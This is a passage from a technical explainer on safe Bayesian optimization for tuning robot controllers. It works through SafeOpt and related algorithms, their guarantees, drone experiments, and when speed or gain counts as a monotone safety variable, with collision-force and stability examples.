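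A norm bound B implies a Lipschitz constant L, which for the example's kernel is B divided by the length scale, so B = 2 gives L = 2 per length scale. With the rigorous β of 5.3, the Lipschitz rule certifies settings up to 0.24 length scales from the seed, while the confidence bounds alone reach 0.16. The Lipschitz rule reaches farther here because it allows for noise only at the tested setting, whereas the confidence-bound rule multiplies the entire uncertainty at the new setting by a β that includes the noise term.

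The original algorithm also keeps the lowest upper bound it has calculated for each setting, so a certified setting stays certified. The practical version used on the drone uses only the latest bound. If the second test in the example had returned 0.9, the upper bound at that setting would have risen from 0.96 to 1.06. The practical version would then have removed the setting from the safe set, while the original would have kept it. Both versions are safe if the theorem's assumptions hold, but removing the setting is more cautious when they might not.

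The drone researchers dropped the Lipschitz constant because it is hard to choose. A value that is too high slows the search, and one that is too low can certify unsafe settings as safe. They argued that the kernel already describes how smoothly danger changes between settings, and that engineers find a kernel easier to specify. Their safety guarantee still holds without the constant, but they can no longer prove that the search will explore every setting it could safely reach.

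Fiedler, Menn and colleagues take the opposite view and base safety on the Lipschitz constant alone. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes that no measurement error is larger than a known number E. If a run at θ returns a danger y, the algorithm certifies θ′ when

y + E + L × distance between θ and θ′ ≤ h

With y = 0, E = 0.2 and L = 2, the rule certifies settings up to 0.40 length scales from the seed. Safety no longer depends on B, γ or β, and the Gaussian process only helps to choose among certified settings. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable.

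The argument for this approach is that engineers can judge the Lipschitz constant L more easily than the RKHS norm bound B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers currently have no reliable way to bound the RKHS norm from established engineering knowledge. L has physical units, and engineers may be able to derive it from physics or a detailed simulation.

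This assumption is still demanding because L has to hold over the whole range, including near instability, where a small increase in gain can cause a large increase in tilt. If danger rises ten times faster there than near the seed, the robot has to take steps near the seed that are ten times smaller than necessary. The engineer cannot safely estimate L by testing widely on the robot, because those tests would themselves have to be safe. The limit E can also be hard to justify when the noise includes gusts or slips.

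## Choosing the next test among settings predicted safe

The confidence bounds on danger usually certify many settings for the robot to run, and the algorithm must pick one of them for the next test. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tried picking the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance, a rule they called Safe-UCB, and found that it can get stuck. Settings at the edge of the certified region may perform poorly, in which case the rule doesn't select them. Without tests at the edge, the region stops growing, and the robot never tries a better setting a little farther out.

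SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed instead, also tests settings that are useful only because the result could show that neighbouring settings are safe. They compared the two rules on 100 random functions of two parameters, with 100 different safe seeds for each function and 100 tests per search. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best setting that a safe search could reach. Both rules very rarely tested a setting below the safety threshold, while ordinary Bayesian optimization did so regularly. The functions were drawn from the same model that the algorithms used, so the comparison shows how the rules differ when the model's assumptions hold. Sui and colleagues also ran experiments with film ratings and recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries, but not with a robot.

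### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt works on a finite grid of settings. For each one it keeps a lower and an upper bound on performance, l_f(θ) and u_f(θ), and on danger, l_g(θ) and u_g(θ). In the original version a single score serves both purposes. A setting is safe if it performs well enough, so danger is minus performance and the limit h is minus the lowest acceptable performance. After every test, the algorithm goes through five steps:

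1. It recalculates the bounds from all results so far and keeps the tightest ones it has found for each setting.
2. It computes the safe set S. A setting θ′ belongs to S if some setting θ in the previous safe set satisfies u_g(θ) + L × distance(θ, θ′) ≤ h, where L is the Lipschitz constant.
3. It finds the possible maximisers M. These are the safe settings whose upper bound u_f(θ) is at least as high as the best lower bound l_f of any safe setting. The others cannot be the best, because some safe setting certainly beats them.
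4. It finds the expanders G. A safe setting θ is an expander if l_g(θ) + L × distance(θ, θ′) ≤ h for at least one θ′ outside the safe set. This is the safety rule from step 2 with the most optimistic danger in place of the most cautious one.
5. It tests the member of M or G with the widest gap between its bounds.

Steps 3 and 4 discard settings that are no longer worth testing. A setting in the middle of the safe region with mediocre performance belongs to neither M nor G, so the robot does not run it again, even if its score is still uncertain. Choosing the widest gap in step 5 balances the two aims without a weighting factor. Early in a search, the widest gaps are usually at the edge of the safe region, so most tests expand it. Later, once tests show that the edge settings are close to the limit, the robot spends more tests on settings that might be the best.

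The engineer can stop at any time and use the safe setting with the highest lower bound on performance. If the engineer chooses an accuracy ε in advance, the search can stop once no setting in M or G has a gap wider than ε.

### Four tests on a grid of five settings

The next example uses the model from the previous section, with a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and β = 2. The single parameter can be 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. Performance must stay at or above −1, so the danger limit is h = 1. The Lipschitz constant is 1.5 per unit, so a step of 0.5 can raise the danger by at most 0.75. The true performances, which the algorithm does not know, are 0, 0.5, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.2, which makes the last setting unsafe. To keep the numbers simple, each test returns the true value.

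The safe seed is 0. The table gives the bounds on performance after each of the first three tests.

| Setting | After testing 0 (result 0) | After testing 0.5 (result 0.5) | After testing 1.0 (result 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 to 0.20 | −0.18 to 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.96 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| 1.0 | −1.59 to 1.59 | 0.06 to 1.42 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| 1.5 | −1.89 to 1.89 | −0.68 to 1.89 | −0.68 to 0.42 |
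| 2.0 | −1.98 to 1.98 | −1.36 to 1.98 | −1.36 to 0.78 |
| Safe set | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| Possible maximisers | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| Expanders | 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Next test | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

After the first test, the danger at 0 is at most 0.20. The danger at 0.5 can then be at most 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95, which is below the limit, so 0.5 becomes safe. The danger at 1.0 could be as high as 1.70, so 1.0 does not become safe. The setting 0.5 is an expander because its danger could be as low as −0.96, which would certify 1.0 as safe. The seed is not an expander because even its lowest possible danger, −0.20, would allow a danger of 1.30 at 1.0, which is over the limit. The gap at 0.5 is also much wider than the gap at the seed, so the robot tests 0.5 next.

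The good result at 0.5 certifies 1.0 as safe. It also rules out the seed as a possible maximiser, because the seed's performance is at most 0.20 while that of 0.5 is at least 0.28. The robot then tests 1.0, which performs worse than 0.5 but well enough to certify 1.5 as safe.

The fourth test, at 1.5, returns −0.5 and narrows the bounds at that setting to −0.67 and −0.29. Certifying 2.0 would require the danger at 1.5 to be at most 0.25, but even the optimistic value is 0.29. No expanders remain, so the safe region stops growing one step short of the unsafe setting. All further tests go to 0.5 and 1.0, the only settings that could still be the best, and the algorithm already recommends 0.5.

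SafeOpt would have stopped at the same place if the performance at 2.0 had been −0.9, which is safe. On this grid, SafeOpt can step outwards only from a setting with a danger of at most 0.25. If the settings were 0.1 apart, it could step from a setting with a danger as high as 0.85. A coarse grid can therefore end a search when the robot could safely have gone on.

### Separate scores for performance and safety

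SafeOpt-MC, the version for multiple constraints in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, keeps separate bounds for performance and each danger. The five steps stay almost the same. A setting counts as safe only if it passes the test in step 2 for every danger, but the evidence can come from different neighbours. For example, one tested setting may show that the tilt will be acceptable, and another that the torque will be. SafeOpt-MC uses only the performance bounds to identify possible maximisers and only the danger bounds to identify expanders.

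A setting counts as an expander if an optimistic result for just one of the dangers could show that a new setting meets that danger's limit. If a robot's tilt is far below its limit but a motor is already close to its maximum torque, the algorithm may test a setting because of the tilt, even though the torque will prevent any expansion. Each such test still narrows the bounds on torque, and once the bounds show that the torque is too high, the engineer knows why the search has stopped in that direction.

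SafeOpt-MC next tests the setting with the widest gap in any score. To put the scores on a common scale, the drone researchers suggest dividing each gap by the standard deviation that the model gave that score before the first test.

The version that Berkenkamp and colleagues flew on the drone finds expanders without a Lipschitz constant. For a safe setting, the algorithm adds a hypothetical noise-free result to the data, equal to the upper bound at that setting. It then recalculates the model and counts how many new settings would become safe. In the example, after the first test, a hypothetical performance of 0.96 at setting 0.5 would raise the lower bound at setting 1.0 from −1.59 to 0.86. That is above the threshold of −1, so 0.5 is an expander.

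Repeating this calculation for every safe setting would be slow on a grid of 10,000 settings, but the algorithm only has to find the widest gap. It first finds the widest gap among the possible maximisers, then checks only the safe settings with wider gaps, starting with the widest and stopping at the first expander. On the drone, each choice took well under a second on an ordinary laptop, so the flights could continue without a break.

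Dropping the Lipschitz constant can also speed up the search. In the example, the lower bound at 1.5 was −0.68 after the second test, so the practical version would have certified that setting then and could have skipped the test at 1.0. However, the practical version lacks a proof of full exploration, and safety at 1.5 would have depended on the model's bounds one unit away from the nearest test.

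### Expanding first, or only where it pays

SafeOpt-MC may test many expanders that perform badly. For example, it is of little use to find many safe settings that all move a robot arm very slowly. Later algorithms differ mainly in when they expand the safe region and in which direction.

StageOpt, which Sui and other researchers published in 2018, separates the two aims. In the first stage, the robot tests only expanders, to learn as much as it can about which settings are safe. In the second, it looks for the best performance within the safe region it has found, typically by testing the setting with the highest upper bound. In the example, StageOpt would choose the same first four tests as SafeOpt. It would then keep testing 0.5, which has the highest upper bound, 0.59. SafeOpt would test 0.5 once more and then return to 1.0, because 1.0 would then have the wider gap, even though its performance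 can be no higher than 0.37.

This separation makes sense when the engineer can count on finishing the first stage, or wants a map of the safe region for its own sake. One map of safe gains could serve several tasks, for instance, if the dangers are the same in each and only the performance score changes. The separation works poorly when the tests might end early. If a battery fails halfway through the first stage, the tests will have revealed a lot about safety but may not have included any good setting. SafeOpt is the better choice in that case because it collects information about performance throughout.

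GoOSE, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), adds safety to an ordinary optimizer that does not account for it. It expands the safe region only when needed to certify a setting the optimizer proposes. The optimizer chooses each proposal from the settings that could still turn out to be safe. If the model has already certified the proposal, the robot runs it. Otherwise GoOSE tests expanders that could help certify it, prioritizing the most relevant, such as those closest to the proposal. This continues until the proposal is certified or the results rule it out, and then the optimizer proposes another setting.

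Directing the search can save many tests when there are several parameters. Suppose the seed is in the middle of a safe square of 41 by 41 settings and the best setting is ten grid steps to its right. A search directed at that setting has to certify a corridor about ten steps long. A search that expands wherever it can would move towards all four sides of the square, which contains 1,681 settings. Turchetta and colleagues report that their method outperformed other algorithms in experiments on safe Bayesian optimization and on exploring environments where actions have predictable effects.

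How well GoOSE works depends on the settings its optimizer proposes. Early in a search, the model's predictions for distant settings are very uncertain, so their upper bounds on performance are high and an optimizer that follows these bounds will keep proposing them. The robot's tests then expand the safe set in one direction after another, much as they would with SafeOpt. GoOSE is most useful when the engineer has some idea of where the good settings are, from a simulator or an earlier robot, and builds this into the performance model.

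### Choosing tests by the information they give

Other rules choose tests by how much they would teach. An early example is *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, 2015), which aimed to learn about a system safely rather than find its best setting. The method uses a probabilistic classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions and chooses tests by their differential entropy, a measure of uncertainty about a continuous quantity. It has an upper bound on the probability of failure, and Schreiter tested it on the task of holding up an inverted pendulum.

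For a normally distributed prediction with standard deviation σ, the differential entropy is

½ ln(2πeσ²)

which increases with σ. Picking the highest entropy is then the same as picking the most uncertain safe setting. SafeOpt also picks the most uncertain setting, but only from the possible maximisers and the expanders. Without that restriction, the robot learns about the whole safe region, including parts that are neither good nor near the edge. This is what an engineer needs for an accurate map, but *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* rejects it for tuning because it uses too many tests.

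A more selective rule asks how much a test at θ would reveal about the danger at some other setting z that the engineer would like to certify. For a Gaussian process this has a simple formula:

information = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation, under the current model, between the noisy result at θ and the true danger at z. After the first test in the example, a test at 0.5 would give 0.85 units of information about the danger at 1.0. Repeating the test at 0 would give only 0.0014 units, because the model's estimate of the value at 0 is already almost exact. SafeOpt made the same choice by comparing gaps.

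The two approaches can lead to different tests when some settings give noisier results than others. SafeOpt's gaps measure uncertainty about the true score but not the noise in the next run. The correlation ρ also accounts for that noise, so a setting where the robot shakes badly counts as less informative. An information rule is therefore attractive when noise varies a lot between settings and the engineer has a good model of that variation. It takes more calculation, because it compares many pairs of settings, and depends more heavily on the kernel, which supplies the correlations. The choice of rule does not make the tests safer, since every rule in this section selects from the same certified set.

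### What the search can reach

Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt finds a nearly optimal setting within the region that it can safely reach from the seed. To define that region, they imagine a search that can learn the danger at any setting it runs to within an error of ε. Starting from a set S of safe settings, such a search can add every setting θ for which

g(θ′) + ε + L × distance(θ, θ′) ≤ h

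for some θ′ in S. From the enlarged set it can add more settings in the same way, and so on until nothing new qualifies. The final set is the reachable region.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and, after enough tests, the recommended setting performs within ε of the best setting in the reachable region. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* extends the result to danger scores that are separate from the performance score. The performance guarantee covers only the final recommendation, so a safe test may still perform poorly.

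A robot with one gain, adjustable from 0 to 10, illustrates what the theorem doesn't cover. The danger is 0.2 for gains from 0 to 3, rises steadily to 1.5 at a gain of 5, falls to 0.2 at 7 and stays there up to 10. The safety limit is 1, and the danger exceeds it at gains between about 4.2 and 5.8, perhaps because the controller makes the robot's arm vibrate. The robot performs best at a gain of 8, which is well within the limit, and the seed is at 1.

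Suppose the danger can rise by at most 1 per unit of gain and measurements are perfect. From a gain of 3, where the danger is 0.8 below the limit, the robot can certify gains up to 3.8 as safe. The danger at 3.8 is 0.72, which is 0.28 below the limit, so the next step reaches 4.08, and the one after that 4.18. The steps keep shrinking, and the robot never gets past 4.23, where the danger crosses the limit, so it settles for the best gain below 4.23.

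It cannot jump over the gap either. If the safety rule certified a gain of 6 from a test at 4, it would also certify every gain in between, because those are closer to 4. That includes 5, which is unsafe. The rule would allow the jump only if its Lipschitz constant were too small, and then it would be just as likely to send the robot into the gap.

With two or more parameters, the search may be able to go around an unsafe region. If more damping suppresses the vibration, the robot could increase the damping at a gain of 4, raise the gain to 6 and then reduce the damping again. Every step would be safe, although the direct path is not. An engineer who already knows a safe setting on each side of a gap can put both in the seed, and the search will expand from both. A later section describes another way to cross a gap, using a backup controller that can interrupt a dangerous run.

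The error ε can keep a search from reaching safe regions. If the danger curve in the example peaked at 0.95 instead of 1.5, every gain would be safe. But a search with ε = 0.1 has to stay 0.1 below the limit when it certifies a neighbour, so it would stop on the way up at a danger of 0.9. A small enough ε would let the search pass the peak, but it would require more tests.

### How many tests the guarantee needs

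The theorem also states how many tests are enough. With β multiplying the standard deviation, as in the previous section, it is the smallest number t for which

t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C(|R| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ)

Here γ_t is the maximum information gain from t tests, λ is the noise variance, and |R| is the number of settings on the grid that the robot could reach if its measurements were perfect.

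The proof divides the search into periods during which the safe set does not change. Within a period, the possible maximisers and expanders can only drop out, because the bounds only get tighter. The robot always tests the widest gap, and the total information available is limited, so after N tests in the period no remaining gap can be wider than

√(Cβ²γ / N)

Once this falls to ε, either the safe set grows and a new period begins, or the search has certified every setting it can reach with an error of ε. The safe set can grow at most |R| times, because it gains at least one setting each time. One last period then identifies the best setting, which explains the factor |R| + 1.

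The bound on the number of tests shows what can make a search long. Halving ε at least quadruples it. The bound also grows with |R|, and halving the grid spacing makes |R| about four times as large with two parameters and about 64 times as large with six. Losalka and Scarlett point to this dependence on grid size as a weakness of the earlier theory. Extra safety constraints also raise the bound, because they increase the information gain.

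The bound is far too high to use as an estimate of how many runs to plan for. In the five-setting example, four tests narrowed every relevant gap to 0.31, while the formula requires about 9,000 tests for the same accuracy with |R| = 4 and β = 2. The bound is so high because the proof has to allow for a safe set that grows by one setting at a time, with a full period of tests before each addition. In practice, one result often certifies many settings and improves the bounds on their neighbours.

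The original choice of β made the theory even more cautious. Sui and colleagues used

β_t² = 2B + 300γ_t ln³(t/δ)

where B here limits the square of the norm. For the first test in the example, with a norm of at most 2 and δ = 0.05, β would be about 136. SafeOpt-MC uses a much smaller factor, based on the bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan. The drone flew with β = 2, so the theorem did not cover its flights.

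### The first flights

The drone experiments were early demonstrations that the method could work on a real robot. They all used the practical version of the algorithm. An overhead camera system measured the drone's position and angle. The table lists the searches in which the task stayed the same throughout.

| Task | Parameters tuned | Safety limits | Flights | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
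| One-metre step, first controller | gains k₁ and k₂ | performance no worse than a threshold near that of the initial controller | 30 | none |
| One-metre step, second controller | time constant τ and damping ratio ζ | performance threshold only | not stated | a serious crash, which ended the search |
| The same step and controller | τ and ζ | performance threshold, and rotation of at most 0.5 radians per second | not stated | none reported |
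| Circle with a radius of one metre, at 1 metre per second | τ and ζ | root-mean-square tracking error of at most 0.2 metres, and the same rotation limit | not stated | none reported |

The search with the first controller took two and a half minutes of measured flight. The algorithm ran its first three tests close together, near the initial gains, while it established which settings around them were safe. It then spaced its tests more widely to expand the safe region, and finally concentrated them around the best gains. The initial controller was stable but performed badly, and the final one moved the drone to its new position quickly and smoothly. A short workshop paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues about the same experiment gives a safety margin of three standard deviations, whereas the full paper gives two.

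With the second controller and the rotation limit, the search chose higher damping ratios, which slowed the rotation enough to allow a slightly shorter time constant. The drone could therefore follow its target more closely without exceeding the limit. The model's length scale of 0.05 for performance was more cautious than this drone required, which suggests that the search used more flights than necessary.

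On the circle, the target moved steadily instead of jumping, so an aggressive controller could follow it without fast rotation. The safe and best values of the two parameters therefore differed between the two tasks.

The papers compare the flight paths before and after tuning, but they do not give a percentage improvement for any of these searches. They also do not compare the result with an expert's hand-tuned controller or with another safe algorithm on the same drone, so it is hard to say how much the method improves on careful hand tuning.

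The safety record is encouraging, but it covers only four searches, three of which finished without a reported violation. If each search had a 30 percent chance of a violation, three searches would still all finish without one about a third of the time. The researchers also chose the kernel, the length scales and the limits knowing how drones behave, and they had only two parameters to tune.

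## Deciding whether a safety variable is monotone

In the drone searches, the model had to learn from flights which direction was dangerous for each parameter. Engineers often think they already know this for at least one parameter. For example, most would expect a robot to be more dangerous when it moves faster. If so, one safe run at a given speed shows that every lower speed is also safe, as long as the other parameters stay the same. This belief is worth checking before giving it to an algorithm, because the same reasoning certifies dangerous settings if the belief is wrong.

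### What the condition requires

Write a setting as θ = (s, x), where s is the parameter in question, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and x stands for all the others. The parameter s is a monotone safety variable if

g(s, x) ≤ g(s′, x) whenever s < s′, for every x.

With x fixed, danger can rise or stay level as s rises, but it can never fall. Danger can vary in any way as x changes, and the condition places no restriction on performance.

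Losalka and Scarlett, whose search algorithms use this condition, also assume that s = 0 is safe for every x. This is a separate assumption, because monotonicity makes s = 0 the least dangerous choice for a given x, but that choice can still be over the limit. For example, s could be the speed of a mobile robot and x the height at which it carries its load. If the load is too high, the robot tips over on a slope even when it is standing still. Driving faster makes this worse, so the danger is monotone in s, but no speed is safe at that height.

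In a later paper, *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) point out that a safe seed can replace the assumption about s = 0, although the search then covers only the settings it can reach from the seed. Their later algorithm also requires danger to rise by at least a known amount for each unit of s, which rules out ranges of s where danger stays constant.

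The two papers suggest that s in robotics could be speed, acceleration, torque, or a "caution" setting that engineers build into the robot. Their main analogy is a drug dose, because the toxicity of many drugs rises with the dose while the benefit may peak at a middle dose.

The earlier paper's robotics test is a simulated pendulum. The variable s is the torque of an initial push, and the danger is swinging past upright. Losalka and Scarlett altered this standard task to fit their assumptions by always starting the pendulum at rest and at least 5 degrees from upright, so it can't swing past upright without a push. Engineers can rarely change a real task so freely, and have to check each candidate variable against each danger.

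### Speed, braking and collisions

A robot that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so its braking distance is

v/a × v/2 = v²/(2a)

At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 0.1 metres from 1 metre per second and 0.4 metres from 2 metres per second. A delay of 0.1 seconds before the brakes act increases the stopping distances to 0.2 and 0.6 metres. Speed therefore meets the condition for this danger. It does not quite meet the minimum growth rate required by the later algorithm, because braking distance has zero slope at zero speed. Using v² as the safety variable solves this, since braking distance is proportional to v².

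Acceleration is less straightforward. If one parameter limits both speeding up and braking, raising it shortens the braking distance but may well increase the risk of spilling a load. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 metres per second squared cuts the braking distance from 0.8 to 0.4 metres.

In a collision, speed determines the force on a person. A simple model treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. If all the kinetic energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, the peak force F satisfies

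½μv² = F²/(2k), so F = v√(μk)

Here μ combines the effective mass of the robot, m_R, with the mass of the body part, m_H:

μ = 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

If the body part is pinned and cannot move, μ is m_R. In every case, the force rises in proportion to the speed.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published this model and its force limits in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the specification's tables of pain thresholds for 29 body regions have since become Annex M of the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025. The standard has had legal effect in the European Union since 7 September 2026. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that a robot system that follows it is now presumed to meet the safety requirements the standard covers.

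The example below uses the 2016 values, but a real design should take its limits from Annex M. The robot is a UR10e, an arm made to work beside people. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) puts the mass of its moving parts at about 30 kilograms. The specification counts half of this as effective mass, which is 15 kilograms when the arm carries no load. For the back of the hand, k is 75,000 newtons per metre, and the force limit is 280 newtons in the first half second and 140 newtons after that. *ISO/TS 15066* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) gives the mass of a hand as 0.6 kilograms. The forehead is twice as stiff as the hand and has a limit of 130 newtons (*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, 2023).

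| Contact | Force limit | μ | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, pinned, first half second | 280 N | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand, pinned, after half a second | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Forehead, pinned | 130 N | 15 kg | 0.09 m/s |

The highest safe speed varies by a factor of 15, but in each row a slower robot is safer. Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification defines a clamped contact in one place by whether the body part can move away, and in another also by how long the contact lasts. It is therefore unclear whether a contact counts as clamped when a robot hits a pinned hand and backs off at once. In this example, the two readings allow speeds of 1.35 and 0.26 metres per second. An engineer has to choose between them to set the limit, but can treat speed as monotone either way.

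The model's effective mass is a rough figure. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that taking half the moving mass often gives a large overestimate, because the true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. Because of this dependence, impact force can fail to be monotone in the speed setting if that setting also changes the robot's path. Suppose that an arm cuts a corner at 0.5 metres per second and hits a pinned hand in a pose with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, producing a force of 306 newtons. At 0.3 metres per second, the arm follows the corner exactly and hits the hand in a pose with an effective mass of 20 kilograms, which raises the force to 367 newtons.

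Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots. On the UR10e, the impact force grew with speed whether or not the arm wore a protective skin, as the model predicts. But when the skin triggered one of the robot's two types of stop against a pinned target, faster impacts led to shorter contacts. Speed is therefore a monotone safety variable for these collisions if g is the peak force, but not if g is how long the hand is under pressure.

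### One gain and three dangers

A controller gain can also be monotone for one danger and not for another. Consider a robot joint with the transfer function

1/(p(p + 1)(p + 2))

which describes how its position responds to a command. Control engineers usually write s for the variable p, but s already stands for the safety variable here. A proportional controller multiplies the position error by a gain K. The joint's motion is then a sum of terms of the form e^(pt), where p is a root of

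p³ + 3p² + 2p + K = 0

The joint is stable if every root has a negative real part, because each term then dies out. As K changes, stability can be gained or lost only when a root crosses the imaginary axis, where p = iω. Substituting this and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

K = 3ω² and ω³ = 2ω

The solutions are ω = 0, where K = 0, and ω = ±√2, where K = 6. For a small positive K, the roots are close to −K/2, −1 and −2, so the joint is stable for all gains between 0 and 6. Above 6, one root is below −3. The three roots always sum to −3, so the other two have positive real parts, and the joint's oscillations grow.

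The gain margin is the factor by which the gain K can rise before the joint becomes unstable. Here it is 6/K, which shrinks as K rises. If an engineer uses K/6 as the danger score, K is a monotone safety variable, and requiring a margin of at least 2 means requiring K ≤ 3.

The table adds two other possible dangers. One is how far a constant push, equal in effect to one unit of command, moves the joint from its target. This distance is 1/K, because the joint comes to rest where the controller's command cancels the push. The other is the time, in seconds, that the slowest part of a disturbance takes to shrink to 37 percent of its size.

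| Gain K | Gain margin | Displacement under a constant push | Time for a disturbance to shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 18 s |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 s |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 s |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 21 s |

Raising the gain K improves safety by reducing the displacement, but it also reduces the margin, which is bad. The time to recover first falls and then rises as K increases, so K is not monotone for recovery time. A joint with zero gain never returns to its target after a push, even though zero gain looks perfectly safe if the engineer considers only the margin.

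If a robot has several safety limits, s must be monotone for all of them. The drone's circular flights did not meet this condition, because a faster response raised the rotation rate and a very slow one raised the tracking error.

### Machines that need a minimum gain or speed

Some machines fall over unless a controller holds them up. A simple model is the transfer function 1/(p − 1). Without control, any error grows in proportion to e^t, so a lean of 5 centimetres becomes 37 centimetres after two seconds. With a proportional gain K, the only root is p = 1 − K, so the machine is stable only when K is above 1, and zero is the most dangerous gain in the range.

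Real actuators respond late. If the same machine's motors act T seconds after each measurement, the equation for the roots becomes

p − 1 + Ke^(−pT) = 0

Setting p = iω gives K cos(ωT) = 1 and K sin(ωT) = ω. The solution ω = 0 gives K = 1, the lower limit on the gain. The upper limit is K = √(1 + ω²), where ω is the smallest positive solution of tan(ωT) = ω. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the machine balances only with gains between 1 and 7.2. With 0.5 seconds, the range shrinks to between 1 and 2.5, and with a delay of one second or more, no gain works. The correction is too weak to stop the fall if the gain is too low, and late corrections overshoot by more each time if it is too high.

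Low speed can be dangerous too. A robot bicycle balances by steering into a fall, which moves its wheels back under its weight. When it leans by a small angle φ, gravity tips it with an acceleration of about 9.8φ. If the controller steers by kφ, the wheels accelerate sideways at v²kφ/b, where b is the distance between the two wheels. The bicycle can recover only if the second acceleration is larger:

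v²k/b > 9.8

With b = 1 metre and k = 1, the robot has to travel faster than 3.1 metres per second. Its braking distance still increases with speed, so speed is monotone for the danger of stopping too late, but slowing down increases the other danger.

Some walking robots have a similar problem. A robot with small feet corrects its balance mainly by where it places the next foot. Between steps it falls like an inverted pendulum, and an error in balance grows as e^(t/c), where t is the time since the last step and c is about 0.3 seconds for a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high. If each step takes 0.4 seconds, an error grows by a factor of 3.7 before the next foot lands. If the robot walks at half the speed by taking 0.8 seconds for steps of the same length, the error grows by a factor of 14. A robot with large feet that always keeps its weight above them does not have this problem,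 and slowing down may make it safer.

### Repairing the variable

When danger always falls as a parameter rises, the engineer can reverse the parameter. For the machine without a delay, the safety variable could be s = 1 − K/K_max, so that s = 0 corresponds to the highest gain. The drone's time constant also needs reversing if the danger is rotating too fast, because small values make the drone respond aggressively.

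If danger first falls and then rises, the engineer can restrict the range to the rising part. Suppose the danger for the balancing machine is how slowly its errors die out. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, they die out fastest at a gain of about 2.2 and more slowly at higher gains, so a range that starts at 2.2 satisfies the condition. But the turning point depends on the delay, and the delay may depend on x, for example if another parameter sets how heavily the robot filters its sensor readings. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the turning point moves to 4.1, so danger still falls between 2.2 and 4.1. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, the highest stable gain is about 2.0, so even the bottom of the range is unsafe. The restricted range has to work for every x the search may try, and it may exclude some good settings.

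Another solution is to choose a different variable. With separate limits for speeding up and braking, the engineer can fix the braking limit at a high value and use only the other one as s. It is also possible to build a caution variable around a setting θ₀ that is known to be safe:

θ = θ₀ + s(x − θ₀)

Here x is the full setting that the search targets, and s determines how far the robot moves towards it. Because s = 0 always gives θ₀, the assumption that s = 0 is safe for every x holds automatically. Monotonicity does not hold automatically, because it requires that danger never decrease along any straight line leading away from θ₀. The arm in the earlier example would fail this requirement, since its gains are unsafe between about 4.2 and 5.8 but safe on either side.

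### What data can and cannot show

Two settings are enough to refute monotonicity. If the robot is clearly more dangerous at a lower value of s than at a higher one, with the same x, the condition is false. The difference has to be larger than noise would explain, though. Suppose peak tilt varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the engineer runs the robot ten times at each of two speeds. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

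2 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.9 degrees

If the true tilt were the same at both speeds, the slower speed would average at least 3 degrees more in fewer than one comparison in 2,000, so a gap that large is strong evidence against the condition. A gap of at least 1 degree would occur by chance in about one comparison in eight, so it is weak evidence. An engineer who compares many pairs should require a larger gap, because the chance that at least one pair shows a large gap by accident grows with the number of pairs.

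No finite set of tests can prove that danger is monotone in s, because it may peak between the tested settings. A robot might vibrate strongly at one speed and run smoothly again above it. If tests measure a danger of 0.3 at s = 0.4 and 0.5 at s = 0.6, the results look monotone even though the danger at s = 0.5 could be 1.2, above a limit of 1. An algorithm that relies on monotonicity would certify s = 0.5 as safe without testing it.

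A Lipschitz constant would limit how high such a hidden peak could be. If danger can change by at most 2 per unit of s, the peak between these two tests is at most

(0.3 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.2)/2 = 0.6

which is below the limit. But this relies on another assumption, and it covers only one value of x. With five other parameters and five values for each, testing three speeds at every combination would take 9,375 runs. An engineer who could afford that many would have little need for the shortcut that monotonicity provides.

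The case for monotonicity therefore has to rest mainly on physics, as it does for braking distance. The engineer can then easily look for exceptions in simulation, by searching many variations of the simulated robot for the pair of settings where danger falls the most as s rises. The few hardware tests are most useful where an exception is most likely, such as near a known vibration, with the longest delay or at very low speed. These tests also have to be safe, so the engineer should work outwards from the safe seed in both directions instead of starting at the lowest value of s, which may be dangerous on a robot that needs a minimum speed or gain.

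## Searching when a safety variable is monotone

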